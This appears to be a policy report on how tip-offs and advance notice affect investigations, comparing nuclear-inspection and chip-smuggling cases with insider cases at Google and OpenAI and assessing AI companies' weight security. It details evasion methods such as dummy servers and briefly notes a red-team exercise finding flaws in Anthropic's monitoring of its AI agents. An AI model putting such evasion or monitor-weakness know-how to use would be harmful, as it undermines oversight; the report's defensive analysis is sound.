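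There is also some evidence that Iraq spied on the inspectors. An opinion article in Arab News describes an Iraqi intelligence officer whose branch, from 1992 to 2003, intercepted the inspectors' communications and recruited spies among them in Baghdad, Bahrain and New York. The officer is anonymous and the article attacks Duelfer's conclusions, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Richard Spertzel, a former inspector, gave USINFO (2002) an account consistent with such spying. An Iraqi official asked a new member of Spertzel's team how far it was from Salt Lake City to Minneapolis, and she had moved from one to the other days before she arrived in Iraq. Neither account shows that an inspector sold Iraq the date of a visit, although a service that read the inspectors' messages might well have learned some dates.

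Iraq's advance knowledge of inspections mattered less than many people thought. The New Yorker's *The Iraqi Bomb* (1993) predicted that the nuclear inspectors probably wouldn't find what Saddam was hiding, but he had already destroyed much of it. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the early inspections were more thorough than he had expected, and in July 1991 he ordered Husayn Kamil to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. The most damaging disclosures of the decade came after Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan in 1995, which forced Iraq to admit that it had been withholding information.

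Iraq had no stockpiles of banned material in early 2003, but British analysts thought it never left such material in one place for more than 24 hours. A belief in leaks is hard to refute because a leak could explain any empty building. Investigators who find nothing on a suspect's drives could make the same mistake, so they should consider whether the suspect ever had the weights before they look for a leaker.

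### Iran and the inspectors' questions

In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are using nuclear material for weapons. Senior Iranian officials had circulated the documents between about 2004 and 2006, while the agency was investigating suspected weapons work, and used them to prepare cover stories and falsify a record. The evidence came from an archive that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018, and Israel's prime minister published some of it a few days after the story appeared. Iran called the accusation a lie.

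Israel had an obvious interest in embarrassing Iran, but the IAEA has since supported its claim that Iran obtained highly confidential agency documents. In May 2025 the agency told its member states that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed them. How Iran got the documents isn't publicly known. An employee may have passed them on, hackers may have copied them, or they may have come from one of the governments that receive the agency's papers.

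These documents helped Iran work out what the agency already knew, and so which lies were safe to tell, though they didn't reveal the date of a raid. An engineer suspected of copying weights could use the same kind of information. If the engineer learns that the company has door records but no record of the file transfer, it makes sense to admit to being in the building and deny the rest. So an investigation can still be worth protecting from leaks after the suspect knows about it. Calculations that count only the time before the first search omit this benefit.

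The agency has sometimes found evidence despite advance notice because uranium is hard to clean up. For months in 2003, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran while it renovated the building. When the inspectors wiped the surfaces in August, their laboratories found particles of enriched uranium. A thief who destroys a drive containing stolen weights leaves no comparable trace in the flat.

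### The voyage of the BBC China

American and British intelligence agencies kept their knowledge of Khan's network secret for years before using it to intercept a shipment to Libya. By 2000 they had begun to penetrate the network, which sold enrichment technology abroad, with the help of at least one source inside it. In the autumn of 2003 they learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya by way of Dubai. At the German government's request, the ship's owner ordered it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers holding thousands of parts and let the ship sail on.

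Only a small circle in Washington and London knew how deeply the agencies had penetrated Khan's network. The shipping company and officials in Germany and Italy also had to know about the operation, but they were told only once the ship was at sea. That left little time for a warning to reach Khan or Libya, and the ship's crew couldn't have done much with one.

Pakistan also learned the details late. According to a later article by Hersh, Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, said that the United States gave him a specific account of Khan's dealings only in October 2003. American officials had raised general worries about Khan earlier, but they apparently held back the details until the operation was under way. In the Arshad Pervez case, by contrast, the State Department sent Pakistan urgent alerts while the undercover operation was still running.

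No one has published the number of people who knew. Suppose it was 20 people for three years, or 720 person-months of exposure. If each had a 0.5% chance per month of leaking, the secret had about a 3% chance of lasting. At 0.1% per month, it had about a 49% chance. The success therefore suggests either that these officers were much less likely to leak than the 0.5% per month in the main example earlier, or that the agencies were lucky. We can't tell which from this success, because operations that leaked early are much less likely to become famous.

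#### What the waiting cost

The network kept trading while the agencies watched. Libya received nearly two tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in 2000 and 2001, and drawings for a nuclear weapon in late 2001 or early 2002. The agencies may not have known about each delivery in time to stop it, so it would be unfair to blame the policy of waiting for all of them. A Congressional Research Service report considers how Khan's sales escaped detection by American intelligence, which suggests that for much of the network's life the problem was that the agencies did not know about the sales. But by 2003 both governments knew that Libya was making progress and had to weigh that against what they might learn from another few months of watching.

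George Tenet, then director of the CIA, defended the wait by arguing that acting early would have removed only part of the network. His argument has some merit. After the seizure, Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes, and Khan confessed on television. But Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, so the seizure doesn't fully explain its decision. Waiting had also turned out badly with Khan before. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan, in 1975 and 1986, because it wanted to keep watching him.

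Investigators missed one container during the seizure of cargo from the BBC China, and it reached Libya in March 2004. The Libyans, who were cooperating by then, reported it.

The network's computer files, the closest parallel to stolen weights in the counter-proliferation cases, caused far more trouble. Investigators found designs for a compact nuclear weapon on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked for Khan. One of them, Urs Tinner, had also been working for the CIA. The Swiss government destroyed its copies of the most sensitive files, then disclosed in 2009 that it had found more in the federal prosecutors' archive. A government that can lose track of copies in its own archive is unlikely to account for every copy that a smuggling ring made in several countries.

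### How an end-use check works

The US Commerce Department visits buyers to try to find out where controlled goods go. It may carry out these end-use checks before granting an export licence, to see whether the customer is real and suitable, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. Commerce has only about a dozen export control officers abroad, each covering several countries, and also sends agents from the United States. Together with embassy staff, they complete about 1,500 checks a year across all controlled goods, not only chips.

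After delivery, the officer usually starts by checking the paperwork for what the exporter shipped, the serial numbers and the address the buyer gave. The officer then visits the site, asks to see the goods, compares their serial numbers with the paperwork and asks what the equipment is for. If the goods are missing or the customer's explanation makes no sense, Commerce can refuse further licences, restrict the company or open a criminal investigation.

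American officers have no police powers in other countries, so their inspections there depend on consent. Some governments want advance notice of each visit, and companies often get it because someone has to unlock the data centre and find the machines. In China, under a 2004 understanding, the commerce ministry arranges each visit and sends its own officials along, so the ministry, and usually the company, knows about a check well before the inspector arrives.

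Before October 2022, delaying a check had few consequences for a Chinese company. Since then, Commerce's policy has been to begin placing a company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder, if the host government hasn't allowed a check within 60 days of the request. After another 60 days, Commerce can start the process of adding the company to the much stricter Entity List. Stonewalling now has serious consequences, but a government that cooperates on day 59 still gives the company nearly two months, which is long enough to ship a warehouse full of servers across the world and bring some of them back.

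Advance notice required by the rules or the host government isn't insider leakage, because nobody betrays a secret, but it can have the same effect on the target as a leak. It is also more predictable, so a smuggler can build a business around it.

### Dummy servers

American prosecutors say this is roughly what happened in the largest chip-smuggling case so far. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment in New York against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The three allegedly sold servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent them on to China in unmarked boxes. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment doesn't charge Supermicro itself.

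Prosecutors say the group prepared for inspections by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines already sent to China. People allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them to the dummies. The dummies allegedly fooled Supermicro's own compliance staff and were also there when a Commerce Department officer visited.

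None of this required a corrupt official. Someone had to know roughly when the checks would happen, but compliance audits and end-use checks are normally arranged with the customer. Two of the accused also worked for the company doing the auditing, so they could learn its plans more easily than most smugglers could. If they passed on audit dates they knew through their jobs, that would be close to insider leakage by company staff, though the audits were routine checks and not steps against a known suspect.

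The alleged scheme is more ambitious than anything in the studies of announced inspections, where restaurants and nursing homes mostly tidied up for a few hours. Because the dummies could stay in the warehouse between visits, an unannounced check might also have failed, at least if the officer only counted boxes and read stickers. Turning on a few randomly chosen machines would probably have exposed the fraud, even if the inspection had been announced a month ahead.

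Other cases show that a simple visit can still work. In August 2025 prosecutors in California charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through other countries. An export control officer in Singapore had gone to check on a customer named on an invoice for more than $28 million of servers, and found no such company at the address. Maintaining fake premises costs money, and a smuggler who doesn't expect a visit may not set them up.

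Smugglers also suspect surveillance without a tip from an informant, particularly once news agencies have covered the methods used. Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. In a message quoted in court papers, one suspect told another to look carefully for a tracker.

No official appears to have been publicly accused of warning a chip smuggler about an inspection, search or arrest. In one documented case, an anonymous informant tipped off investigators instead, prompting the Singapore investigation that led to fraud charges against three men in February 2025. The lack of known leaks is only mildly reassuring, because most of the prosecutions are recent and leaks in earlier police cases often took years to come out. Smugglers who can move chips through shell companies and predict most inspections may also have had little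 reason to pay for a warning.

### A bribe, an alliance or a rule

It matters which of these produced the warning, because the remedies have little in common. A bribed official acts alone and in secret. Screening, audits and a small team may all help, and a colleague who notices something odd will usually recognise it as wrong. None of the counter-proliferation cases here includes a proven bribe for a warning. Prosecutors accused Pervez of bribery over an export licence, but the jury didn't convict him on those charges.

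An official who protects an ally may pass every background check. The Near East bureau's diplomats could protest openly to their superiors because keeping Pakistan as an ally was American policy. Higher pay or a polygraph test would have made no difference. The working group therefore didn't tell the bureau until after the arrest, which it could do only because its chairman, who was inside the State Department, agreed to it. Officials could face the same conflict over stolen weights if the buyer were a company in a friendly country that also hosted American data centres or military bases. It would be wise to decide beforehand who may delay telling the diplomats, and for how long, because each department will have its own view of the national interest during a case.

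When the rules require advance notice, punishing the officer who gives it is pointless, because the officer is following instructions. Governments can negotiate shorter notice, as the IAEA did in the 1990s. Under its Additional Protocol, which many states have accepted, inspectors can ask for access to a location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the same site. That is short enough for some nuclear material, but even two hours is ample time to copy model weights, so shorter notice won't do much to stop someone determined to keep a file.

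One warning can also involve more than one of these. A foreign ministry might receive formal notice of a search, as procedure requires, and a minister might then warn the suspect to protect a national company. Investigators would know only that the flat was empty, and the American side could find that no one on its own list had done anything wrong.

### From crates to files

The BBC China was at sea for days, in a known place, with its cargo in numbered containers, so investigators could wait for a convenient port. A file transfer gives them no comparable period in which to intercept it. The Pervez operation kept some steel out of Pakistan, and the BBC China operation kept some centrifuge parts out of Libya. To do the same for weights, investigators would have to catch the thief before the first transfer, which leaves very little room for a long undercover operation.

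Waiting is therefore riskier. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 5% chance each month of passing the weights to someone new. The chance that this has happened at least once is about 14% after three months of watching and 84% after three years, about as long as the agencies watched Khan's network. Watching might still be worthwhile if the thief has already sold the file and investigators want to find the buyers. If the thief seems to hold the only copy, the case for moving quickly is much stronger, even with weaker evidence.

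AI chips are a partial exception because they are physical goods, so customs officers can find, count and seize the machines that a recipient needs to run stolen weights. But seizures limit the scale of use more than they prevent it. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, just enough to load a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. With a handful of these servers, a recipient could study the model or strip out its safeguards. Offering the model to millions of users would take thousands of servers, and an order that large is much harder to hide from chipmakers.

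Officials would probably be about as willing to put an alliance ahead of a prosecution in AI cases as in nuclear ones, since that choice has nothing to do with the goods. Stealing inspectors' questions, as Iran did, would probably also be about as useful. The physical evidence that saved some nuclear inspections is the part that applies least to AI.

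## Insider investigations at AI companies

Two US criminal cases show how little time an AI company and the FBI may have once they suspect an employee. In December 2023 Google questioned an engineer, Linwei Ding, about files he had copied. In September 2026 OpenAI found a recorder hidden in a conference room, and nine days later the FBI arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan. Both men had one-way tickets abroad. Ding took documents about AI hardware and software, not weights, and OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan took weights. Nobody has publicly claimed that an official or a colleague warned either of them.

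### Google and Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its AI models. He uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) reports that, to avoid detection, he first copied the material into Apple's Notes app and turned the notes into PDFs. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. During the same period, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan.

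Google apparently noticed nothing until early December 2023, when it detected some newer uploads. An internal investigator questioned Ding on 8 December, according to the indictment. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. He also signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google had now told Ding of its suspicion, which probably only a few other people knew about.

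On 14 December he booked a flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned by email. NDTV Profit reports that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google, so the download came after the interview. The timing suggests that the interview hurried him, but he was already promoting a company whose sales pitch relied on his knowledge of Google's systems, and he might have downloaded the files and booked the flight anyway.

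Google's decision to question him is easier to defend given what it knew at the time. It had found some uploads that might have had an innocent explanation, but had not yet found the hundreds of older files. Leaving his access in place for another three weeks is harder to defend, because he knew about the inquiry and could still use the network.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his older network activity, which revealed the earlier uploads. Security staff collected his laptop and phone from his home on 4 January. FBI agents searched the house on 6 January, the day before his flight.

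By then Ding had received at least three warnings from his employer: the interview, the locked laptop and the visit to his home. The search was still of some use, and investigators also had evidence that he couldn't easily destroy. He had uploaded the files to a Google Cloud account, for which the FBI obtained a separate warrant, and Google had its own logs of the uploads.

Google's review also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in early December to make it look as if Ding was in the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern and places Ding in China at the time. The intern may have known nothing about the theft. But if Google had tried to keep its inquiry secret, someone willing to do Ding this favour might well have warned him, particularly once investigators started asking about door records.

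#### From arrest to appeal

Agents arrested Ding on 6 March 2024, two months after the search, while he was still in California. Prosecutors initially charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft and added economic espionage the following year. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of each.

On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too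 low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, five Chinese entities in all (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The indictment had been public for more than two and a half years, so the entities had warning and plenty of time to move money or equipment out of American reach.

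A thief who expects such a short prison sentence may value a tip-off mainly because it helps them keep the stolen material and the business built on it.

### OpenAI and Abdulrahman Alfozan

Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, an offense that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still untested. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

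The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint, in which prosecutors set out the main events. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) adds details of the company's inquiry. OpenAI described its handling of the employee's access in a New York Times story, which Khaleej Times carried as *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The last two columns of the table are inferences from these accounts.

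| Date in 2026 | Alleged or reported event | Who probably knew | What Alfozan might have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Alfozan plugs a recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room | Alfozan | Not applicable |
| 30 September | A team that looks for surveillance equipment finds it | The search team, other security staff, some executives | That the recorder was gone, if staff removed it |
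| Early October | OpenAI analyses copies of the recorder's data, puts a camera in the room and refers the matter to the FBI | Also technical staff, lawyers and FBI agents | The new camera |
| 5 October | The camera films him looking behind the television; staff find a second recorder in a bag he left in another room | Also the staff who opened the bag | That someone had opened the bag |
| Undated steps before the firing | OpenAI gradually limits his access, then suspends it, puts him on leave and takes his equipment | Also IT and personnel staff, probably his manager | Each lost permission, then the leave itself |
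| 8 October | Prosecutors ask a judge to seal the case | Also a judge and court staff | Nothing, unless someone told him |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI fires him | His family, soon afterwards | Everything |

Prosecutors asked the court to seal the case, arguing that he had the means to flee and would have an incentive to do so if he learned of it before his arrest, according to Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. He was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on 12 October. If a court clerk had told him about the case on the evening of 8 October, he could have looked for an earlier flight.

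The ticket isn't evidence that anyone warned Alfozan. Public accounts don't establish when he booked it, and he may already have been planning to move. Investigators found notes suggesting that he meant to collect his devices before leaving OpenAI, according to 24 Chasa's *Инженерът на OpenAI, обвинен в шпионаж, поддържал контакт със саудитска кралска особа*, which cites CBS News. His lawyer objects to the prosecutors' reading for a different reason, which is that Alfozan had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November and so may have intended to come back. His alleged behaviour on 5 October also suggests that he didn't yet know about the inquiry, because he probably wouldn't have walked back into the room to look for his recorder if he thought the company had found it.

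#### How access was reduced

OpenAI says it coordinated the timing of the firing with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The gradual reduction in access before that was a compromise between protecting sensitive material and avoiding suspicion. The company can remove the most valuable permissions first, and an engineer who loses access to one folder may blame a software fault or a routine review. Those explanations are much less plausible once someone has lost all access, gone on leave and handed over a laptop.

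Alfozan therefore probably knew before the arrest that OpenAI suspected him of something. Sealing the papers kept secret only that prosecutors had charged him. How useful that secrecy was depends on when he went on leave. If it was only hours before the arrest, he had little time to act, but if it was several days, OpenAI took a considerable risk that he would depart early.

The speed of the case kept other risks low. If 40 people knew about it for all nine days, which is probably too high a number for the first few days, the total exposure was about 12 person-months. At the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.5% per person per month, the chance that nobody leaks is about 94%, compared with 30% for the same team over six months. Even at a monthly rate of 2%, the chance over nine days is about 78%.

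OpenAI also used its own AI models to help analyse the recorder. If they replaced outside forensic consultants, slightly fewer people may have known about the investigation. But a suspect could also use a similar tool to find out about an investigation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026) reports that Alfozan allegedly asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, executives' locations and calendars. If such a tool can search the security team's calendar or chat messages, an entry such as "call with FBI" could warn a suspect even if no colleague leaked anything. John Beliveau, the US Navy investigator who searched case files for a contractor, needed a job at the investigating agency to do so, but a suspect with such a tool would not need to work in security. The queries do leave a record, and prosecutors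 are now using Alfozan's against him.

#### What was already gone

Much of the alleged damage had probably happened before OpenAI found the recorder. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of recordings on the engineer's laptop and say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. A device installed on 28 September can't have made all of those recordings. He also allegedly uploaded some files to Dropbox and used AI to make transcripts, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities*.

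He earned a base salary of $385,000 plus shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that in May he answered that he would not leave until his stock vested. If the allegations are true, the unvested shares seem to have given him a reason to stay at OpenAI, but his pay apparently didn't deter him from breaking its rules.

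#### Since the arrest

Alfozan's wife and baby flew out the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for their tickets, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk, even though the Saudi consulate had offered to cover his bail and to refuse him travel documents if he was released, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. A grand jury indicted him on the single interception charge on 27 October.

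In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. His trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

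The quick arrest stopped the suspect from catching his flight on 12 October, but prosecutors had to bring the charge they could support after nine days. If investigators had watched him for longer, they might have built a stronger case, or they might have found no more evidence before he left. Waiting would have been hard to justify when his ticket was already booked.

### Other employees who learned of an inquiry

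Prosecutors arguing that Alfozan should stay in custody pointed to Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter employee whom they accuse of giving Saudi officials information about users. In 2015 Twitter confronted him, put him on leave and took his laptop, which protected users' data from further searches but left him free to leave the country. A prosecutor told a court in 2019 that he returned to Saudi Arabia with his family within days of learning of the investigation, and that there was evidence the Saudi government had helped him, according to The Seattle Times' *Federal prosecutors block the pretrial release of Seattle man accused of spying*.

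An insider can destroy or invent evidence in even less time. Prosecutors alleged that when FBI agents came to the home of Ahmad Abouammo, another former Twitter employee, and asked about a $100,000 payment, he went downstairs and printed a fake consulting contract to explain it while they waited. A jury convicted him in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia.

Cutting off an insider's access can warn them that they are under suspicion. Prosecutors have charged Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google engineer, and two relatives with stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors allege that after Google revoked her access in August 2023, someone used a computer linked to her and her husband to look up how to delete messages and how long phone companies keep them. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) notes that Google spotted the suspicious activity and promptly reported it to law enforcement.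 Prompt reporting helps the FBI, but it can't undo a warning the suspect has already received.

In civil cases, the company may warn the suspect deliberately. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleges that he had accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files in late July, shortly before resigning. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August and then wrote to Li to demand the files back, so he learned of the inquiry from the company. A demand like this can be effective against someone who has a career to protect and a lawyer advising him to cooperate. A thief who planned to sell weights to a foreign state would be more likely to respond by hiding the copies.

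### What can't be learned about corruption

In all these cases, the employer or the FBI gave the suspect the first known warning while doing its job. The cases are therefore good evidence of how suspects use a few days or minutes of warning. They provide almost no evidence of how often officials or colleagues leak, because no leak is known in any of them. Suspects who escape after a tip-off are less likely to end up in a public trial, so the fact that Ding and Alfozan were still in the country does not show that secrecy usually holds.

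The company's actions can also hide a leak. If Ding had flown to Beijing a week after his interview, investigators would have blamed the interview and might have missed a colleague who had told him about the older uploads. To detect leaks, an agency therefore needs to know exactly what the company revealed to the suspect and when, including through small changes such as a permission that stopped working.

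### Cutting access or keeping quiet

A company that suspects an employee of taking model weights has to balance preventing another copy against keeping the employee unaware of the investigation. This tradeoff affects decisions about interviews and what to tell other staff, as well as the employee's access. Interviews may quickly clear an innocent person or produce a useful lie, but they reveal which files the company is asking about. Telling many staff may bring in witnesses and stop colleagues from sharing passwords, but more people could then alert the suspect.

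The best choice depends largely on whether the suspect already has the file. Let q be the chance that they do. If they don't, let a be the chance that they would copy it while the company waits. If they do, let b be the chance that a quiet inquiry recovers the only stolen copy. Suppose that cutting access always alerts the suspect and ruins any chance of recovery, and that recovering the only copy is as good as preventing the theft. Waiting is then better when

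q × b > (1 − q) × a.

In the best case of the earlier example, a small and fast team had at most a 27% chance of recovering the file. If the suspect has a 10% chance of copying the file during the wait, the company should keep quiet only if it thinks there is more than a 27% chance that the file has already been stolen. That threshold rises to 65% if the chance of copying is 50%. It drops to about 4% if the company can quietly reduce the chance of copying to 1%, perhaps by removing access to the weights during a routine review while leaving access to email and ordinary code in place.

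These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out two considerations. An arrest has value even when the file is lost, which favours waiting, but a suspect who already has one model may also take the next one, which favours cutting access. The strongest result is that discreetly cutting part of the suspect's access can make waiting much safer, provided the suspect doesn't recognise the cut. The suspect is less likely to recognise it if the company changes permissions regularly.

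Limiting who makes the decision also helps. McConnell, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, recommends an insider-threat programme that brings together legal, compliance, personnel, IT and security staff. This group is more likely to notice that an employee's odd downloads coincide with undisclosed business trips, as they did in Ding's case. But not everyone in it needs to know the suspect's name. Personnel staff can prepare the paperwork for a suspension on the day, and an IT administrator can change a list of permissions without knowing which person on it prompted the change.

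Confronting a suspect in stages makes little sense. Ding kept his network access for 21 days after his interview, and the FBI didn't search until eight days after that access was suspended. If the FBI is ready, the company can remove all access as agents begin their search. If the FBI isn't ready and the suspect can still open the weights, the company may have to cut access anyway, even though this will alert the suspect.

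## Assessments of AI company security and of controls that do not depend on surprise

If a company makes its weights hard to copy, a leak about an inquiry does less harm, because a suspect who is warned will still struggle to take them. Google and the FBI had to act before Linwei Ding's flight because he already had the files. Most assessments of how well AI companies protect their weights use a five-step scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024).

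### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker a company at that level should be able to keep out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from weights to the research ideas behind AI models, and the last column of the table gives its measures against insiders. Ideas leak more easily than a weights file of a terabyte or more, so a company protecting only its weights could probably manage with somewhat less protection.

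| Level | Attacker the company should withstand | Attacker's budget, up to | Measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 | Basic good practice |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Common industry practice, with some limits on who knows what |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or a disgruntled employee | $1 million | An insider-threat programme, formal classification of data, separated networks |
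| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | $10 million | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | $1 billion | The same kinds of measures, with the strictest compartmentation |

The scale is based largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, but only two specialised in insider threats. The researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins, and asked the experts to score from 1 to 5 how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. A level generally includes defences against every method that scored above 1 for the kind of attacker it is meant to stop.

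The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but their answers varied widely on bribery, extortion and planted job applicants. The scale is therefore probably a better guide to how a company would cope with hackers than to how it would cope with its own staff. SL3 also groups disgruntled employees with criminal gangs, although a company that can keep a gang out of its network might still have little protection against an engineer who is already inside.

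### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that the two were "not even fully" at SL3, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, rates frontier AI companies slightly higher, at roughly SL3.

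Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in a risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, explains that the company designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel hacking methods. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. (Anthropic calls its protections ASL-3, which is the company's own standard and not the same as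 RAND's SL3.)

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defined sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition does not require special skill. It covers an engineer whose ordinary job involves those systems, and it might cover some staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds also run Anthropic's Claude models. These protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Against them, the company relies heavily on noticing the theft and on the police.

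Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, because it is adding computing power from several providers, some with weaker security than others, and attackers are gaining better AI tools. It also thinks that its defences against distillation will make theft more attractive, because the weights are worth more to rivals if they can no longer learn much from a model's answers.

### How assessors reach a rating

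An assessor can interview staff, read the company's policies and records, and hire testers to attack its systems. Interviews may uncover shortcuts that staff take, but employees may not know about a weakness or may not want to admit to one. Documents describe how a system should work, so they probably won't mention a forgotten account that can still open the weights. A test attack can prove that a weakness exists but can't rule one out, because the testers may have missed a way in or run out of time.

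Corrupt insiders are especially hard to simulate. A tester can borrow an engineer's account and try to copy a dummy file, which is a good test of the technical controls. But the tester doesn't have the engineer's friendships with colleagues, who might approve a request from a friend that they would refuse from a stranger.

A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the exercise found several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic has fixed some of them. The exercise tested the monitoring of AI, not the protection of weights, but it suggests that a few weeks with real access can show outside testers more than a company's published description does.

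The methods used for the December ratings are not public, so readers can't tell whether the assessors tested the controls or only asked about them, or whether they judged the two companies in the same way.

The companies' own publications also leave out a lot. Anthropic listed ten security controls in both of its 2026 risk reports. In February, only one had a visible redaction. In August, the company blacked out caveats on six without identifying which. The change could mean that the controls have more gaps than before, or that Anthropic examined them more honestly. Anthropic has a good reason for the secrecy, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders to take the strength of most of these controls on trust.

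Redaction protects against outsiders more than insiders. Anthropic withholds parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety and security goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. It shares the full version with every full-time employee, so any employee planning a theft can read it, though the company may well need its staff to know the goals.

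An independent reviewer with access to the full text could settle some of these questions. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

### Controls that still work after a warning

Four kinds of control make copying harder even for someone who knows investigators are coming. The first three in the table protect only the copies that the company still holds. The fourth, encryption tied to particular machines, can still help after a file has left the company.

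| Control | Maturity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Needs no new technology | Slower research and debugging |
| Approval by a second person | In use at Anthropic | Delays, and approvers who stop paying attention |
| Limits on outgoing data | In use at Anthropic; OpenAI also lists controls on outgoing data | Slower legitimate transfers between sites |
| Encryption tied to approved machines | Chips are on sale; protection of a whole frontier training system is unproven | Major engineering work and dependence on the chipmaker |

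#### Fewer people, and two at a time

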